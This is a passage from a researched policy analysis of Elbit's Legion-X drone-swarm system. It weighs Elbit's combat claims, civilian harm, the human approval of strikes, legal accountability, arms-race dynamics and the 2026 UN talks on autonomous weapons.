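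Globes' *Xtend to supply Israeli army with 5,000 assault drones* reports that XTEND also beat Elbit and other bidders to win a tender to supply Israel's ground forces with 5,000 attack drones for about 20 million shekels. So an Israeli infantry company that has Elbit's swarms may still be attacking with another manufacturer's drones.

The IDF makes the Atalef ("bat") family of attack drones itself. Its Yiftach unit developed them after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to JNS's *A glimpse inside the IDF's secret labs*, which calls the Atalef one of the central weapons of the war in Gaza and Lebanon. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the IDF, suicide drones such as the Atalef eventually accounted for most of the Hamas fighters it killed in Gaza. Rafael, another Israeli arms company, makes a small loitering munition called the Spike Firefly, whose name is easily confused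 with FUSE's FireFox.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has made a more specific claim than Elbit about ground robots. In October 2024 it released a video of unmanned M113 armoured carriers and D9 bulldozers in places that appeared to be in Gaza. *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* (Lappin, 2024) reports IAI's statement that its technology had enabled "fully robotic combat missions", including clearing paths and dealing with improvised bombs. IAI said that the group also included drones, but the video did not identify them. A robotic bulldozer in Gaza is therefore evidence for IAI's system but doesn't show whether Elbit's Rook was used.

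Elbit's other products can also be confused with Legion-X. Sky Rider, an Israeli unit that flies Elbit's Skylark reconnaissance drone, has killed more than 700 Hamas and Hezbollah fighters, according to Ynet's *Israel's elite drone unit emerges as lethal force*. In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz used leaked military files to describe "Server in the Sky", software on Elbit's much larger Hermes drones. The software detects and classifies targets and decides whether to track them or pass them on to commanders, pilots or troops, according to the Haaretz report as quoted in The Canary (2026).

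Server in the Sky does some of what Elbit advertises for Legion-X, which makes it more believable that the IDF would trust such software in combat. But the leak concerns a separate system, and recognising a target from a large aircraft differs from dividing a search among several quadcopters.

### "Battle-tested" and a million flight hours

The 2021 flights are the obvious basis for Elbit's claim a year later that the Legion-X software was "battle-tested". The claim would be fair if an older version of the software directed the paratroopers' drones.

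A Thor drone that finds a rocket launcher has been tested in battle, even if a soldier steered it the whole way. To test the swarm software, several machines would have to divide a task in combat, preferably while the enemy jammed their radios or shot some of them down. Elbit would then have to tell buyers what the swarm found, what it missed and how often the operator had to take over. The brochures give no results, and no unit, place or date for the claim.

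Elbit's rating of Dominion-X at technology readiness level 9, the top of the scale, does not prove combat use either. DefenseMirror's *Israel's Elbit Systems Develops Dominion-X Autonomous Operating System for Unmanned Platforms* says the rating indicates "operational maturity". In the US defence department's version of the scale, level 9 means that a system in its final form has worked under mission conditions. A realistic operational test can count, so a system could reach level 9 without being used in combat.

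The 2021 flights can account for very little of the million flight hours that FUSE advertises for its whole portfolio. If each of Mem's 30 sorties had used five drones for an hour, the swarms would have flown 150 hours over Gaza, or 0.015% of FUSE's total. The rest could include later combat, but also training, trials and border patrols by single drones. For example, according to Rozouvan (2025), in *Austrian Armed Forces receives 350 Elbit Systems' Magni-X UASs*, Austria confirmed in December 2025 that it had received 350 of Elbit's Magni-X drones and would soon send them to units for trials.

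Many of the hours in FUSE's other figure, more than 100,000 hours of autonomous operation on the ground, may come from tractors. Bluewhite, the vehicle-autonomy company that FUSE bought in May 2026, was already advertising more than 100,000 autonomous hours "across agricultural and defense platforms", according to Ynet's *Elbit's FUSE buys Bluewhite to expand ground robotics and autonomy portfolio*. In an interview with Robotics Tomorrow (2024), Bluewhite said it had logged more than 50,000 hours on American farmland.

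FUSE does not say it took its figure from Bluewhite, and two companies can reach the same round number separately. But the figures match too closely for the 100,000 hours to be read as time Rooks spent in combat.

Elbit Systems also says that FUSE's products are "operationally deployed" and support "ongoing operational missions and force modernization programs". The "operational missions" probably include Israeli combat, because the IDF has used small drones heavily since 2023. The "force modernization programs" could include an army that is still learning to use its new equipment. Elbit is describing FUSE's Israeli and foreign customers together, so the statement is not specific evidence about Dominion-X or Gaza.

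### Civilian harm

No available source links a civilian death or injury to Legion-X, though there is serious evidence about small armed drones in Gaza. NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) collected witness accounts, and the Israeli military told NPR that any suggestion it intends to harm civilians is unfounded. Syed and colleagues (2026) examined medical images and other forensic evidence from patients treated in Gaza in August and September 2024. But a witness or doctor can't normally tell which command software, if any, was directing a drone.

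The same difficulty would apply to a strike that a Legion-X swarm helped to prepare. In 2021 the drones searched for launchers among homes and schools, and other weapons did much or all of the firing. If one of those strikes killed a resident, investigators would find the remains of a bomb or mortar round, and the drones that located the target would probably not appear in the record.

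## Who answers for a strike, and do such swarms feed an arms race?

Elbit Systems' 2022 sales brochure offers Legion-X missions with autonomy ranging "from remote control to fully autonomous capabilities", and promises a coordinated strike "after human confirmation". In Israel Hayom's *Sci-Fi-style weapons aim to change future of warfare*, a journalist's account of visiting Elbit's laboratories in 2021, engineers from the division behind Legion-X go further. They describe a vision in which "entire theaters will fight autonomously, without a single human being directly involved", after which the robots would report that they had finished and life would return to routine.

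These statements can all be true. A drone can launch itself, choose a route, search a street and hand over to a fresh drone, yet wait for a person's approval before it attacks. A soldier who approves strikes from a tablet several kilometres away might not count as "directly involved" in the fighting. But the engineers were describing a long-term aim, and their remarks don't commit Elbit to keeping the approval step once armies can do without it.

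Elbit also does not explain what enforces the approval step. The software might keep a munition unarmed until the operator sends approval from a tablet. Approval might also be a setting that the buyer can change, or only an instruction in the manual. Elbit says Legion-X supports "unlimited" concepts of operations (ways of using the system), which suggests that buyers have a good deal of freedom.

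Elbit mentions approval in the brochure's paragraph on urban warfare but not in the one on protecting troops on the move. To protect those troops, it offers to intercept people and vehicles as well as drones, by means that include "kinetic" ones (physical force, such as gunfire). Elbit's general promise of human confirmation may cover both missions, but it refers to a "coordinated strike", which arguably doesn't include a single shot at one intruder.

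Elbit does not define what the operator sees or for how long, though both matter as much as the approval itself. An operator who watches a man and the street around him for two minutes can judge what he is doing, but one who has a few seconds to answer from a cropped still can do little more than check that it shows a person.

### How approval could become a formality

The worry about accountability starts with the number of machines, since Elbit is selling a way for one person to supervise several. In *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, a paper from the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, the Israeli reserve officers Gabi Siboni and Erez Winner write that direct control of every machine becomes impossible as the number grows. The software therefore has to choose routes and allocate targets.

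The software also determines what the operator sees, because it directs the cameras and selects which objects trigger an alert. An operator can't take account of something that never reaches the screen, such as a family that another drone filmed entering the building an hour earlier. Siboni and Winner also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation because it seems faster and more objective than one's own judgement. Under time pressure, the operator may confirm whatever the software proposes.

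Tal Inbar, the drone expert who commented on the 2021 Gaza flights, said in an interview reprinted by UAS Vision that operators of large swarms "don't necessarily know or control in real time" how the drones carry out their mission. An operator can judge whether a man is armed without knowing why a drone turned left. But if the software sends five drones to one street and none to the next, all the alerts will be about people in the first street, and nobody may be able to explain afterwards why the drones were sent there.

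How much of this applies to Legion-X depends more on the number of alerts than on the number of drones. Four or five drones over open fields might raise a handful of alerts an hour, few enough for one person to examine each, while the same drones over a market could raise hundreds. The worry is reasonable, but Elbit has published no alert rates, and there appears to be no public study of Legion-X operators.

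Siboni and Winner expect human control of swarms to weaken gradually as an army introduces AI to help people cope with too much information, then shortens the time for review, and later lets the system attack certain categories of target by itself. Their warning is harder to dismiss because both want Israel to build more swarms, and Siboni advises the IDF and the security industry. To keep people in control, they want military doctrine to define what information the person approving an attack must have, when to authorise it, how to stop it, and what that person is responsible for if it goes wrong. Elbit's public material does not answer any of these questions for Legion-X, although the IDF may have classified rules that do.

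### Operators, design and the law of war

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, looked for legal safeguards in the design of three Israeli weapons that can loiter before attacking: Rafael's L-Spike, IAI's Harop and Elbit's SkyStriker. His paper *Compliance by Design V*, published in September 2026 by the Lieber Institute, a centre at West Point that studies the law of war, found that all three rely on the operator to distinguish combatants from civilians, judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and call off the attack if necessary. Mako found no sign in public documents of fixed software limits that would do this independently, and concluded that "compliance remains an operator practice, not a technical property of the system."

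Mako thinks this arrangement can work when the radio link holds and attacks come slowly. Jamming, haste and crowded streets undermine it. Exports also pose a problem, because a foreign buyer may train and oversee its operators differently.

Mako did not examine Legion-X. With SkyStriker, the operator designates a target, and the munition tracks it and can circle back if the operator aborts. Legion-X can find possible targets and alert the operator to them, so its operator relies on software at an earlier stage. Mako's concern therefore probably applies more strongly to Legion-X, unless Elbit has built in safeguards that it does not advertise.

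It is less clear how much law a designer could build in. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the military value of the target and on who is nearby, and there is no agreed formula for weighing the two. Simpler limits are feasible, such as a boundary the weapon cannot cross or an expiry time on each approval. Legion-X has no-fly zones, which are one such limit, but the operator sets those too.

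According to Mako, Israel holds that the existing law of war applies in full to weapons with autonomous functions, and that human judgement remains essential throughout a weapon's life. Israel is a party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions but not to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 obliges members to check whether new weapons are lawful. Israel carries out similar reviews anyway, and calls them the best available way to ensure armies use only lawful weapons. Such a review could require Elbit to enforce approval in the software. Outsiders would probably not find out, because states rarely publish their reviews.

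Supporters of these systems usually argue first that they could protect soldiers. Colonel Arik Avivi, then the outgoing head of the weapons department in Israel's ground forces command, told Israel Hayom that winning a war still requires a ground advance, but that new tools could "prevent unnecessary loss of life". Elbit's engineers said sharing live video would also make strikes "far more accurate".

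Residents might benefit as well. A frightened soldier entering a dark room may shoot at the first movement, but an army can accept losing a drone, so it can let the drone wait. A Lanius carries a small charge, so it should also endanger fewer neighbours than an aircraft bomb.

These benefits depend on how an army uses the system. In 2021 the swarms mainly found targets for other weapons, so a small charge on the searching drone would not have protected civilians from those weapons. A commander who risks no soldiers may also order attacks that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of civilian harm with and without a swarm, so the humanitarian case is plausible but untested.

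### Who would be responsible?

Suppose Legion-X flags a man carrying a long object. He is a plumber with a length of pipe, but the operator approves an attack within five seconds and a Lanius kills him.

Investigators would probably start with the operator. Criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended or knew, so an honest mistake in combat is usually not a war crime. An operator who approved every alert without looking would have a weaker defence, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction.

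The commander may deserve more of the blame. Commanders decide whether to use a swarm in a residential street, how many machines to give one person and how quickly that person must respond. The law of war requires them to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and giving an operator more alerts than anyone could check might breach that duty. Commanders can also be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, but that doctrine fits this case poorly because an operator who believed a faulty label may not have committed a crime.

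Israel would be responsible for unlawful conduct by its forces even if no court convicted anyone. The plumber's family would still have to find a court that could hear their claim and make the state pay. Suing Elbit would be hard too. The family would need to show that the software was defective, probably with classified evidence. And although the approval step gives the resident some protection, it would also let Elbit argue in its defence that a soldier approved the shot.

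Mako notes that major militaries hardly dispute that humans remain legally responsible, but proving responsibility for a strike may be harder. An inquiry would need the image the operator saw, the label the software attached to it, and the time between the alert and the approval. Siboni and Winner want the IDF to document human decisions in its swarms. Elbit's brochure does not list an approval log among Legion-X's features, although the system may keep one.

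### Is there an arms race?

A purchase becomes part of an arms race when one side buys because a rival has bought, and buys more or sooner than it otherwise would have. Signs of a race would include officials citing a rival's swarms, orders rising sharply after a rival's announcement, and armies cutting tests or loosening approval rules to keep up. Competing products are weak evidence by themselves. Elbit and XTEND, for example, compete for contracts from the same army.

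Cooperation seems to make drones more effective, which is one reason to expect an arms race. In *Swarm Weapons* (2018), a thesis he wrote as a US Air Force major, Sean Williams simulated drones with two hours to find and destroy 200 targets across 1,590 square miles (about 4,100 square kilometres) while facing 50 threats. A thousand drones acting independently destroyed 94 targets (47%), while 800 cooperating drones destroyed 110 (55%), nearly 50% more per drone. Both groups had the same sensors, range and weapons. The cooperating drones did better because they spread out to cover gaps when some were lost and called in neighbours to attack a target again if necessary.

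The result does not transfer easily to Legion-X. Williams had one cooperating drone for every five square kilometres, so gaps mattered a great deal, whereas Elbit's search kit puts four scanning drones over a single square kilometre. The advantage also depends on the drones exchanging messages, and an enemy with good jammers might force them to operate independently. In a shorter article about the research, Williams (2018) named the communications network as an unsolved problem.

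Williams's drones put possible targets in a queue and waited for a person to approve them. He found that an enemy could manipulate the swarm if no human was in the loop. If one person approved all 110 targets that the swarm destroyed, that person had about 65 seconds for each, or less if the queue included false alarms. The swarm gained its advantage with human approval in place, but a larger or faster swarm would leave less time for each decision.

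Governments have watched each other's programmes. Williams opened his thesis with Chinese and Russian proposals to arm swarms and China's aim of having operational swarm algorithms by 2020. The US Strategic Capabilities Office had already launched 103 drones from F-18 jets and was developing a swarm of 1,000. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were using small swarms with software from the startup Swarmer. A person sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first.

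Siboni and Winner argue for an Israeli swarm force in arms-race terms. They say that Israel's enemies can adopt commercial technology quickly, that an army without swarms will struggle to understand how to defend against them, and that Israel cannot wait for mature systems. These are a think tank's recommendations, though, and don't show why the IDF places its orders.

Israeli ambitions for drone swarms have grown. In 2021 Israel Hayom predicted that the IDF would need fewer drones because each would fly farther and carry a larger warhead. Five years later, FUSE described attacks with hundreds of them. The war in Ukraine showed what masses of cheap drones can do, and it is a more likely cause of this change than any rival's version of Legion-X.

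Elbit's known sales to Britain and the US Army look more like ordinary procurement than an arms race. Exports could still spread the technology and prompt a buyer's neighbours to respond. Rafael's L-Spike family has reached 41 countries, according to Mako. But there appears to be no documented case of a country buying a swarm because another had bought Legion-X.

An arms race over speed would be more dangerous than one over numbers. Elbit's engineers told Israel Hayom that intelligence which took half an hour to reach a battalion commander in the 2006 Lebanon war would now arrive in seconds. Once software has removed the other delays, human approval of the attack may be the longest one left. In its 2026 brochure, Elbit markets the MagniXor munition for "time-sensitive" targets, which may move or disappear before anyone can decide whether to attack.

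The pressure to let software fire will probably be greatest in defence, where an army facing dozens of incoming drones may have only seconds to respond. Letting software shoot down drones is a much smaller step than letting it attack people, but Elbit offers its force-protection kit for use against both drones and people.

### The UN talks

International rules could slow an arms race if the main arms producers accepted them. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters).

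The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The convention has only 128 members, so the campaign's total must include countries outside it.

Much of the final night's dispute was over the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that most states had backed a proposal to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028, but that its supporters weakened it through concessions. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by half past three the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

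Consensus gives every member a veto, so Løvold thinks states wanting a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament.

Israel's opposition fits its view that existing law and national reviews can deal with autonomous weapons. In Løvold's account, Russia and the United States did most of the blocking, so it is unclear from the talks whether Israel would have vetoed a treaty alone. If supporters adopted one outside the convention, Israel could decline to join.

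Even a binding treaty might not cover Legion-X, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and Elbit says a person confirms each strike. Much would depend on the wording. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Under such a rule, a state using Legion-X might have to show that its operators understand what the software is doing and can stop an attack. Elbit's brochures do not contain enough detail to establish either.
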